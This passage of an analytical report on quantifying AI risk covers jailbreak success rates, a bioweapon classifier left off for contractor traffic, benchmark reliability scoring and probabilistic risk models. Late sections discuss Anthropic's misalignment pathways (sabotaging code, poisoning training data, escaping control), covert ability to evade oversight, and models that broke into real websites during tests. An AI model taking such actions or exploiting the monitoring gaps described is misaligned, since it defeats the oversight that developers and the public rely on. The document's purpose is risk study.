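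The Gray Swan figures describe attacks, not ordinary use. The company uses methods from its public competitions, in which people win prizes for getting past safeguards, and the attacks can take one message or several. Very few chatbot users ever try this, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.4 percent by the number of requests a service handles in a year. The rate is a conditional likelihood, like the one security analysts use for nuclear sites, and it still has to be combined with how many people attack. It also doesn't measure how useful the answer was to the attacker. A successful attack may produce a paragraph found in any library or a step the attacker could not have worked out alone, and the severity rating should reflect that difference.

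The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, and totals from Gray Swan's competitions cast doubt on it. In one tally, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages got past the safeguards. If each message independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, or 26 percent, ever succeeded. Those who did succeeded an average of 133 times each.

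Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages. The models also differed, and several messages may belong to a single attack rather than count as separate attempts. But it is hard to explain the pattern without large differences in skill. Suppose nine attackers in ten have no chance and the tenth succeeds in 14 percent of attempts, for an average of 1.4 percent. After 100 attempts each, about 10 percent of the attackers will have succeeded, compared with 76 percent if every attacker had the same 1.4 percent chance per attempt.

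The 76 percent figure would then be too high for a randomly chosen attacker and too low for a skilled one, whose chance is practically 100 percent. It would also be too low for attackers who learn from each refusal, or who read about a working method online and need only one attempt. An assessor who wants a cumulative rate should measure it directly, by giving each tester a fixed number of attempts and counting the testers who succeed.

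A company can also control the number of attempts. If it detects failed attacks and closes an account after the tenth, an attacker who can't open new accounts has a 13 percent chance of succeeding at least once at GPT-6.2 Astra's measured rate, instead of 76 percent. This limit has a reduction factor of 0.83 and leaves the model and its filters unchanged. Without such a limit, the company would need to reduce the rate per attempt to about 1 in 2,000 to get the chance over 100 independent attempts below 5 percent. Showing this by testing would take about 5,800 attempts with no successes.

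### A safeguard that isn't running

A safeguard can perform well in every test and still have no effect on part of the traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a case. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with classifiers, programs meant to block any exchange in which its models would help somebody build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

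About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even a less capable group of attackers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed that anything was missing.

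A yes-or-no question such as "Do you run a classifier against biological weapons?" would have had the answer "yes" throughout those eleven months. Neither would a better estimate of the classifiers' accuracy have helped. The missing quantity is coverage, the share of the relevant cases that reach the safeguard at all:

share of risk left = coverage × (1 − reduction factor) + (1 − coverage)

Suppose a filter checks only 80 percent of traffic and stops 95 percent of the dangerous requests there. If dangerous requests are equally common in all traffic, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 24 percent of them get through, nearly five times the 5 percent expected from its test result.

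| Stopped where the filter runs | Coverage | Share of dangerous requests left |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 100 percent | 5 percent |
| 95 percent | 80 percent | 24 percent |
| 99 percent | 80 percent | 21 percent |
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 10 percent |

Making the filter five times less likely to miss barely helps, while extending it to most of the unprotected traffic removes more than half of what is left. A second filter doesn't help much either if the same setting turns it off. Two independent filters that each stop 95 percent would together leave 0.25 percent if they covered all traffic, but if 20 percent of the traffic bypasses both, they leave 20.2 percent.

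Coverage also has to mean the share of dangerous traffic that passes through the filter. Attackers who find out which route has no filter will use it. If half of all dangerous requests come that way, 52.5 percent of them get through, even though the filter still covers 80 percent of ordinary traffic. This was possible in Anthropic's case. According to The Next Web, the company thinks somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. thezvi suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have often found a way around them rather than a jailbreak that works against them. The tests that produce a per-attempt rate don't check for such routes.

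The harm seems to have been small. Anthropic had one of its models read every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the models, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse.

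This is fairly good evidence, but thirty clean transcripts are compatible with misuse in up to about 10 percent of the exercises, and the whole review depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it now thinks other gaps of the same kind are more likely to exist. Its February report rated the risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms. The company has since raised that rating to low because it learned that its list of routes was incomplete, not because a classifier performed worse than expected.

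In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. The company ended this access the day it learned of it from an outside tip.

A safeguard's performance can change even where it does run. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions. The company checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful content, but "generally" doesn't specify a rate, and a reduction factor from before the retraining applies to a classifier that the company no longer uses. An assessor should record which version a factor belongs to and measure it again after each change.

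A company can measure coverage and accuracy together by sending known dangerous test requests through every route, including internal and contractor ones. A few requests are enough to discover a missing filter, because a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests has only a 1 in 400 chance of missing two in a row. Confirming that a filter works takes more requests. If it stops all 59 test requests on a route, the company can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent there, so testing five routes takes about 300 requests.

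## Adding failure modes into one score

Most schemes add up the risks of the separate failure modes to get one score for the whole system. If the risks are expected losses, the total is the system's expected loss. For example, if a health chatbot's dangerous replies cost $12 million a year on average and its privacy leaks cost $3 million, its expected loss is $15 million a year. This is true even if both failures tend to happen in the same months, because averages add up whether or not the failures are independent. But the assessor has to avoid counting a loss twice, since two errors that hit the same patient can cause only one death.

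Clemens, in *Risk Assessment*, warns that an analyst who finds every hazard acceptable may wrongly conclude that the whole system is acceptable. Suppose a company accepts any failure mode with an expected loss below $100,000 a year, and its chatbot has 60 failure modes with an expected loss of $80,000 a year each. All 60 pass, but their combined expected loss is $4.8 million a year. The company could also get a $150,000 failure mode under the limit by listing it as two.

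### Total loss and the chance of any failure

A total expected loss doesn't give the chance that something goes wrong. If failures are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a system has 20 failure modes, each with a 5 percent chance of happening in a year and a loss of $1 million.

| How the failures are related | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one failure |
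|---|---|---|
| They all happen together or not at all | $1 million | 5 percent |
| They are independent | $1 million | 64 percent |
| No two ever happen in the same year | $1 million | 100 percent |

An insurer that covers many such systems mostly needs the expected loss. A company that would have to withdraw its product after a single failure needs the figure in the last column, so it must know how the failures are related. The distinction matters less when failures are rare. If each of the 20 had a probability of 0.05 percent, adding the probabilities would give 1 percent, almost the same as for independent failures.

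McGregor and colleagues define a reliable benchmark as one that informs real-world decisions for a specified time "with no failures". A score based on that definition would measure the chance of at least one failure, but BenchRisk's score is a sum over failure modes, so a fatal problem lowers it only by that problem's share of the total. Suppose the failure modes in a dimension have severities totaling 10, and a benchmark's makers have dealt with all of them except one of severity 1.0. The benchmark scores 90 even if that failure makes it useless.

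### BenchRisk's results

BenchRisk adds up a benchmark's points in each of its five dimensions and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100:

dimension score = 100 × points earned ÷ total starting severity

McGregor and colleagues then report the mean and the minimum of the five scores. These are the results for seven of the 26 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Minimum |
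|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 | 4 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 43 | 59 | 68 | 34 | 42 | 5 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 28 | 54 | 24 | 65 | 39 | 42 | 24 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 0 |

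Seven of the 26 benchmarks have a minimum score of zero, six of them because of longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low longevity scores more to the benchmark authors' goals than to poor design. Most of the authors are academics, and conferences encourage them to publish their data. Comprehensiveness is also weak, since 16 benchmarks have no mitigation for a task too broad to cover properly. Consistency is among the best dimensions, and 18 benchmarks have some protection against a poorly performing marking program.

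### What the mean and the minimum leave out

When scores are averaged, a strong dimension can make up for a weak one. WinoGrande's 86 for consistency offsets its 4 for longevity, although consistent marking doesn't help a regulator who needs the benchmark to work for years. HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Extra Hard have the same mean, but their lowest scores are 5 and 24. Averages over failures have the same weakness. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the newest AI agents break rules much less often overall, but high-severity violations persist. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common failure, and even rare severe failures can stop a company from using an agent.

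The mean also gives each dimension equal weight, however much risk it contains. Suppose the failure modes in one dimension have severities totaling 4 and those in another total 16. Removing 2 points of risk raises the smaller dimension's score by 50 but the larger one's by only 12.5. Benchmark developers could therefore raise the mean four times as much, for the same reduction in risk, by working on the smaller dimension.

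Using the minimum of the five scores prevents a strong dimension from offsetting a weak one, but it discards the other four scores. BBQ and RealToxicityPrompts both have a minimum of 0, although BBQ scores 54 points higher on correctness and 61 higher on consistency. Longevity is the lowest score for 21 of the 26 benchmarks, so the minimum mostly measures longevity. For users who can ignore longevity, dropping it raises WinoGrande's minimum from 4 to 33 and its mean from 51 to 63, but barely changes AILuminate's figures.

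Random rating errors also lower the minimum. If all five true scores were 50 and each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean would still be about 50, but the minimum would average about 38. With more dimensions, the minimum would be even lower on average, because there would be more scores that could be too low.

Neither AILuminate's mean score (74) nor its minimum (51) gives the chance that the benchmark is sound in all five dimensions. If its five BenchRisk scores were independent probabilities of having no failure in each dimension, their product would be about 21 percent. The scores aren't probabilities, so this is only an illustration. But users who need a benchmark to be reliable in all five dimensions should expect failures more often than either the mean or the minimum suggests.

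### The authors' own benchmarks

At least four of BenchRisk's 11 authors also worked on AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest score. Sean McGregor, Heather Frase, Alicia Parrish and Chris Knotz are all listed as authors on *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025). McGregor also leads a workstream in the AI risk working group at MLCommons, the organization behind AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*.

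McGregor and colleagues mark three benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk. The mean scores of these three average 55, compared with 38 for the other 23. But one of them, the MLCommons benchmark that preceded AILuminate, scores only 41, so shared authorship doesn't guarantee a high score.

McGregor and colleagues expect the earliest benchmarks to have an advantage, which can arise even if the scoring is fair. If the makers of another benchmark solved the same problem in a way that isn't on the list, they get no points for it until somebody adds their solution.

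### How the list sets the weights

The score also depends on how finely the list divides the failures. Suppose a benchmark has one failure mode of severity 0.9, which its makers have not mitigated, and one of severity 0.3, which they have fully mitigated. They have removed 0.3 of a total severity of 1.2, for a score of 25 percent. If the list instead splits the mitigated failure into three failure modes of severity 0.3 each, the score doubles to 50 percent, although the benchmark is the same.

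| How the list describes the failures | Total severity | Severity removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open failure and one mitigated | 1.2 | 0.3 | 25 percent |
| Mitigated failure described as three | 1.8 | 0.9 | 50 percent |
| Open failure described as three | 3.0 | 0.3 | 10 percent |

Splitting a category doesn't change the total expected loss if the new categories don't overlap. If a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous replies a year, an assessor can divide them into 700 about adults and 300 about children, and the total is still 1,000. In BenchRisk, every failure mode starts at a likelihood of 1.0, so splitting one into three triples its weight unless someone also divides the severity. Giving each of the three mitigated failures a severity of 0.1 would bring the score back to 25 percent.

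An assessor can check for this effect by merging failure modes that share a cause and recalculating the scores. If two systems change places, their ranking depended on the wording of the list rather than a difference in risk.

### Failures missing from the list

Even a BenchRisk score of 100 covers only the known risk. AILuminate scores 75 for longevity, but that score should be about 63 if the list omits longevity failures whose combined severity is a fifth of the listed total and none of AILuminate's mitigations help against them.

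The private version of ARC-AGI had a failure of this kind because contestants could evaluate their systems so often. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that every competition used the same 100 hidden puzzles and that each score could reveal a little about them. If a team changes how its program handles symmetrical shapes and the score rises from 40 to 41, the hidden set probably contains a puzzle that involves symmetry. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's successor, adds that teams can learn from such changes unintentionally. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites earlier work by Blum and Hardt showing that developers can fit a system to a hidden test this way without seeing it.

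Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose a team submits 1,000 versions of a program, each of which solves 40 percent of new puzzles on average. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best will solve about 56 puzzles in a set of 100. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but a team that keeps its best result will still tend to overestimate its program.

The new failure mode that McGregor and colleagues proposed would cover repeated evaluation, but another problem is harder to fix by extending the list. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colors in its reasoning, although the test gave it only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. They infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised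 the scores. If the public and hidden puzzles are very similar, a model can do well on the hidden ones by learning from the public ones. BenchRisk already lists a similar failure mode, in which questions have known properties that allow unrealistically high scores. It credits developers' lack of access to the test set as a mitigation, but keeping the hidden puzzles secret wouldn't stop a model from learning from the public ones.

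Incomplete coverage is common in safety testing. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for predefined risks that researchers already understand, and two test for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 list the risks they leave out or similar limits.

Comparing two separately written lists can show roughly how many failure modes both teams missed. Suppose each team lists 20 failure modes, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it may have found half of all failures, which suggests a total of 40. The teams listed 30 between them, so about 10 are missing. In the British hospital study, about 17 percent of the failures listed appeared on both groups' lists. If the lists were about equally long, the same calculation suggests that the groups missed about as many failures as they found. The true number could be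 higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

### Attempts to validate BenchRisk

McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with models' later progress on only seven benchmarks. Models improved most slowly on the private version of ARC-AGI, the only one of the seven with a high longevity score. Even if longevity scores were unrelated to progress, there would be a 1 in 7 chance of this result.

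The timing also helped, because the comparison for ARC-AGI ended in mid-2024, when the best score on the hidden puzzles was well below its later level. That score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the 2024 competition. By 2026, the best model scored 93 percent on a separate "semi-private" set, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

BenchRisk gives the public version of ARC-AGI a longevity score of 9 and the private version 52, but secrecy may not be why the benchmark lasted as long as it did. In 2024, the three best systems on a leaderboard that used both public and semi-private puzzles averaged 54 percent on the public ones and 48 percent on the semi-private ones. Models had made little progress on either kind for years, probably because the puzzles were hard.

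A larger study, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), is not much more conclusive. Reuel is also an author of BenchRisk and BetterBench. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, which happens when the best models score too close together to tell apart, and found high saturation in 29 of them, with no meaningful difference between public and private ones. The researchers conclude that hiding the questions doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, about one of those four would be saturated instead of two, which could easily be chance.

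Their measure also depends on a debatable choice. The index is

saturation = exp(−(score gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

where the gap is between the best model and the fifth best. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate the standard error. On a test with 1,000 questions, scores of 90 and 88 percent give an index of 0.94, or "very high" saturation. Using all 1,000 questions gives 0.13, or "low". Akhtar and colleagues report that this change leaves the order of the benchmarks mostly the same but keeps only 18 percent of them in the same category.

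Saturation isn't a direct measure of reliability, because models may reach the top of a benchmark by getting better at the task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles had risen from 24 to 91 percent in a year. A rise like this can come from real progress, from fitting systems to the test, or both.

McGregor and colleagues also compared BenchRisk with BetterBench and found no significant relationship in any dimension. They had expected this for longevity, because publishing test data raises a benchmark's score in BetterBench and lowers it in BenchRisk. They explain the other four results by saying that the schemes measure different things. That may be right, but they also write that researchers and decision-makers want the same things in those four dimensions, which should produce at least some agreement. The lack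 of a relationship could equally mean that one of the schemes is inaccurate. The sample is again too small to tell, because even with all 26 benchmarks, only a correlation above about 0.39 would be statistically significant.

A better test would collect cases in which a benchmark misled somebody and check whether they happened more often with low-scoring benchmarks.

### When developers aim at the score

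If people start choosing benchmarks by their BenchRisk scores, benchmark developers will try to raise them. This can be useful, because developers can use the list of failure modes to find what to fix. But some points take very little work to earn. McGregor and colleagues note that any benchmark could score highly by limiting its stated scope to what its questions cover. For example, a developer whose "medical safety" benchmark covers only doses could rename it "dose safety". Users would be less likely to misunderstand the results, but a hospital that needs to know about medical safety in general would still have no suitable benchmark.

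Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics invite gaming and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This can happen even if every author answers honestly. Suppose each mitigation for a failure mode really removes 30 percent of the risk, but the committee has rated half of them as removing 50 percent and half as removing 10 percent. If authors choose mitigations without regard to points, the errors roughly cancel out, but authors who want points will choose the overrated ones. Two of these would appear to leave 25 percent of the risk but would really leave 49 percent.

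ARC-AGI's organizers have tried to limit this kind of targeting. For ARC-AGI-2, they use one hidden set of 120 puzzles for scores during a competition and another for the final result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that the official leaderboard for the newest version never reports results on the public puzzles and doesn't allow harnesses, which are programs built around a model to help it with a task. The ban makes a difference. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special test setup.

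BenchRisk's maintainers can't keep their failure modes secret in the same way, because benchmark authors need the list to know what to fix. The maintainers could instead ask for evidence for a random sample of each benchmark's "yes" answers. If 30 percent of the answers were false, checking ten would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

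## Estimating residual risk with explicit probability models

The main alternative to multiplying ratings is to write out the path from a cause to the harm, estimate every step in real units, and calculate how much harm to expect. Each step gets a conditional probability, the probability that it happens if the earlier steps have happened. Analysts usually put a range on each estimate, so the result is a distribution of possible losses instead of a single score.

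### A method for AI risks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version of this for AI. Like the equation that safety engineers use, it starts from the frequency of an initiating event. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable number of scenarios that represent the whole risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
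2. Build a model of each scenario. For attacks, it has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that provide evidence about how much an AI model would help.
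5. Ask experts how the four factors would change if attackers had a model with given scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Murray and colleagues have tried the method most extensively on cyberattacks, measuring the harm in dollars. The example below uses invented figures to apply their four factors to criminals who break into small companies' networks and demand a ransom. The safeguards are the AI developer's, such as refusing requests and closing accounts.

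| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 5 | 2 percent | $1 million | $2.0 million |
| AI without safeguards | 40 | 8 | 4 percent | $1 million | $12.8 million |
| AI with safeguards | 40 | 6 | 2.5 percent | $1 million | $6.0 million |

Giving the attackers AI at most doubles each factor, but the damage rises 6.4-fold, from $2 million to $12.8 million. The safeguards then cut it by 53 percent, to $6 million. Since $2 million of the damage would happen without AI, the model adds $10.8 million without safeguards and $4 million with them. The safeguards therefore remove 63 percent of the damage the model adds. BenchRisk starts every failure at a likelihood of one and has no baseline to subtract.

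The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Without AI, an attacker might have a 20 percent chance of getting into the network, a 25 percent chance of then reaching the important files, and a 40 percent chance of locking them before anyone reacts. Multiplying these gives 2 percent. Writing out the steps shows where AI could matter. Help with getting in could raise the overall chance of success up to fivefold, while help with a step that attackers already complete 95 percent of the time could raise it by at most about a twentieth.

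The questions for experts in step 5 can be very specific. Murray and colleagues cite Righetti, who asks how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. An expert can disagree with an answer to that question without disputing the rest of the model.

### Simulating the losses

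For step 6, experts give each factor a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws a value for every factor from its range, multiplies them, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose the experts are 90 percent sure of each of these ranges for the attackers who have AI with safeguards:

| Factor | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
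|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 40 | 20 to 80 |
| Attempts each per year | 6 | 3 to 12 |
| Chance of success | 2.5 percent | 0.6 to 10 percent |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $100,000 to $10 million |

If the errors are independent and each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average yearly damage has a median of $6 million and a 90 percent range from about $340,000 to $105 million. Its mean is higher, about $27 million, because a few very bad cases raise it. The average yearly damage has an 11 percent chance of exceeding $50 million.

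The simulation also helps a company decide what to study. Most of the spread in yearly damage comes from uncertainty about the damage per success. If insurance records narrowed the damage per success to between $500,000 and $2 million, the range for yearly damage would shrink to between about $1 million and $38 million. Learning the exact number of attackers would hardly change that range.

The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If the AI model turns out to be more capable than the experts thought, their estimates of the number of attempts and the chance of success will probably both be too low. In the extreme case, where all four estimates are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree, the 90 percent range runs from $37,500 to $960 million.

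Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused by AI to check such models against. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks such as job losses. Because few people know both AI and the field in question, they also use language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. This makes the method cheaper, but if the language models overlook the same things as the experts, agreement between them is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

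The indicators are another weak point, because a mapping from benchmark scores to damage stops working once the newest models have saturated the benchmark.

### Representing a shared cause

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. They list Bayesian networks among the remedies. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a box for each uncertain event and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. Every box has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of its causes. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the matching entries:

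P(all events) = product, over the events, of P(event, given its direct causes)

Suppose the health chatbot has two checks on its replies, a filter and a second program that compares doses with a reference. Both use the same drug database. For 5 percent of dangerous replies, the database entry is out of date, and each check then misses the reply 80 percent of the time. When the entry is current, the filter misses 5 percent and the second check misses 10 percent. The network has an arrow from the database to each check, so

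P(both miss) = 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.037

An assessor who tests the checks separately will find overall miss rates of 8.75 and 13.5 percent. Multiplying them gives 0.012. For the chatbot's 1,000 dangerous drafts a year, that is 12 replies reaching users instead of 37. The two calculations also give different advice about what to improve:

| | Dangerous replies per year, plain product | Dangerous replies per year, network |
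|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 37 |
| Filter misses half as many replies when the entry is current | 9 | 34 |
| Half as many out-of-date entries | 8 | 21 |

The company would see little difference between the two improvements if it used the plain product, but the network would show that updating the database prevents about 16 dangerous replies a year and improving the filter only about 2.

Analysts can also use the model to estimate what caused a failure. If a dangerous reply reaches a user, the probability that the database entry was out of date rises from 5 percent to about 87 percent (0.032 ÷ 0.037). The company should therefore check the database first and expect similar failures for other medicines with outdated entries.

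A network needs more estimates than a product does. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies the model. The network also includes only the shared causes that somebody thought of. If the analyst forgets the database and draws two unconnected boxes, the network gives the same result as the plain product.

### R-BED: separate pathways and tested controls

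Srivastava, whose framework R-BED appeared in November 2026, starts from a similar chain of conditional probabilities but is stricter about what can go into it. R-BED divides harm into three pathways, each with its own formula. For the health chatbot, they could look like this:

| Pathway | Example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The chatbot gives a wrong dose and a patient takes it | P(failure) × P(harm if it fails) × average severity |
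| Misuse | Somebody uses the chatbot to plan a poisoning | P(attempt) × P(success despite the controls) × average severity |
| Intended behavior | The chatbot correctly says that a symptom is usually harmless, and a patient with the rare serious cause waits too long | P(harm) × average severity |

The distinction matters because a mitigation may act on only one pathway. A filter that catches every wrong dose does not help a patient who waits too long. Testing for errors would not reveal that harm either, because the chatbot made no error. Some losses may belong to more than one pathway. If the overlap is unknown, Srivastava treats the sum across pathways as a safe upper bound.

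R-BED credits a control only if a test has measured its effect, whereas BenchRisk gives full credit to any control that exists. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of assurance: the control exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have shown that it meets a threshold set in advance, and an independent party has verified those tests. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, a control has to reach at least the third level before anyone can rely on it.

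The test should compare how often failures lead to harm with the control on and with it off. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 does with it. The rate falls from 30 to 1.25 percent, which suggests a reduction factor of 0.96. But with so few cases, the rate without the control could be as low as 17 percent and the rate with it as high as 7 percent. Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it and gets 0.41, so this evidence supports a reduction factor of only 0.59.

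An assessor then records an upper bound on the residual risk or explicitly declines to estimate it, and never enters zero by default. If nobody can estimate how many people will try to misuse the chatbot, the entry for misuse is "unresolved". The company can't approve an ordinary release while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm remains unresolved. In a scheme that adds up ratings, an assessor could leave the item out, which would make the total risk look lower.

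If an assessor multiplies 95 percent confidence bounds on the failure rate, the chance of harm and the severity, they can be only 85 percent confident in the product, because the three 5 percent chances of error could add up. To be 95 percent confident in the product, the assessor needs about 98.3 percent confidence in each bound.

Under R-BED, evidence can also expire when the system changes. An assessor declares which parts of the system each test result depends on. By default, a major change to a part invalidates the results that depend on it critically, requires a new test for those that depend on it less, and calls for a human review of those it barely affects. For example, a major update to the chatbot's model would invalidate a filter test that used the old model's replies. The rules don't cover a series of small changes that add up to a large one, and Srivastava suggests that organizations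 set their own limit for cumulative change.

R-BED doesn't produce an overall score, so it can't rank two chatbots. Srivastava has not validated it in practice, and warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. R-BED's stricter requirements will probably make assessments slower and leave many entries unresolved. For a product that could seriously injure people, delays and unresolved entries are better than an invented number, but a small company with a low-risk product may find the extra work hard to justify.

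### Anthropic's argument in words

Anthropic used a factored argument of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report, but with words in place of most of the numbers. One part of it concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model does something, or plans to, that a well-informed and reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic considers only misalignment that could contribute to a catastrophe. It describes eight pathways, such as hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models, poisoning the data used to train those models, and escaping from the company's control. It divides the risk as follows:

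total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The risk through the eight pathways is again a sum of three risks. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if it would appear in so few that testing could miss it. For each of the three,

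risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

These are the levels that Anthropic assigns:

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed; expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive and severe | Very unlikely; no separate level for harm | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent and severe | Expected harm low | Likely |

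Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and argues that its list of pathways is sufficient.

The formula is sound, but readers can assign very different numbers to the words used in it. One reader may take "likely to be mitigated" to mean that 60 percent of the harm is prevented, and another 95 percent. They would put the unmitigated fraction at 40 and 5 percent, which changes the product eightfold. If they also disagreed about whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, their results for unknown pervasive misalignment could differ by a factor of 50 before they considered mitigation.

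Anthropic's overall risk rating has changed little over the past year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company rated it very low in February 2026. In April, after developing the much more capable Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating to "low". The April wording shows the difficulty of using broad levels, since the company thought the risk had risen but not by enough to reach the next level.

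SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the August change to incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems during tests. According to thezvi, the company's argument about the eight pathways still led to "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. thezvi also points out that the total couldn't have been lower than "low", because the engineered risk alone is "low" and a sum of risks is at least as large as its largest part.

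### A premise that many claims share

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. This claim supports several terms in the formula without corresponding to any one of them. The company treats the lack of evidence for severe misalignment as a sign that there is little of it, which is reasonable only if misaligned models would leave evidence. thezvi reports that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

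In a Bayesian network, covert capability would be a shared cause, like the drug database. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of having this capability. Pre-release tests and later monitoring each miss the model 80 percent of the time if it has the capability and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. The chance that both miss it is then about 6.6 percent, and 97 percent of that comes from the case in which the model has covert capability. With these invented figures, better evidence about covert capability would be much more useful than a further improvement in ordinary monitoring.

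Anthropic's case for mitigation relies partly on a chain of events. A misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, some attempts would occur where the company monitors its models, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would respond. If 80 percent of attempts are monitored and the monitors catch 30 percent of those, each attempt has a 24 percent chance of detection. After ten independent attempts, the chance of detecting at least one is 94 percent.

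thezvi doubts that the company would notice. In one evaluation, the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. Had each of those occasions carried an independent 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody would notice the open connection, discovery would have been practically certain. The chances were evidently not independent, because nobody was looking for that problem on any of the occasions. A large number of attempts helps only if the monitors can recognize what the model is doing.

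### What the outside reviewers found

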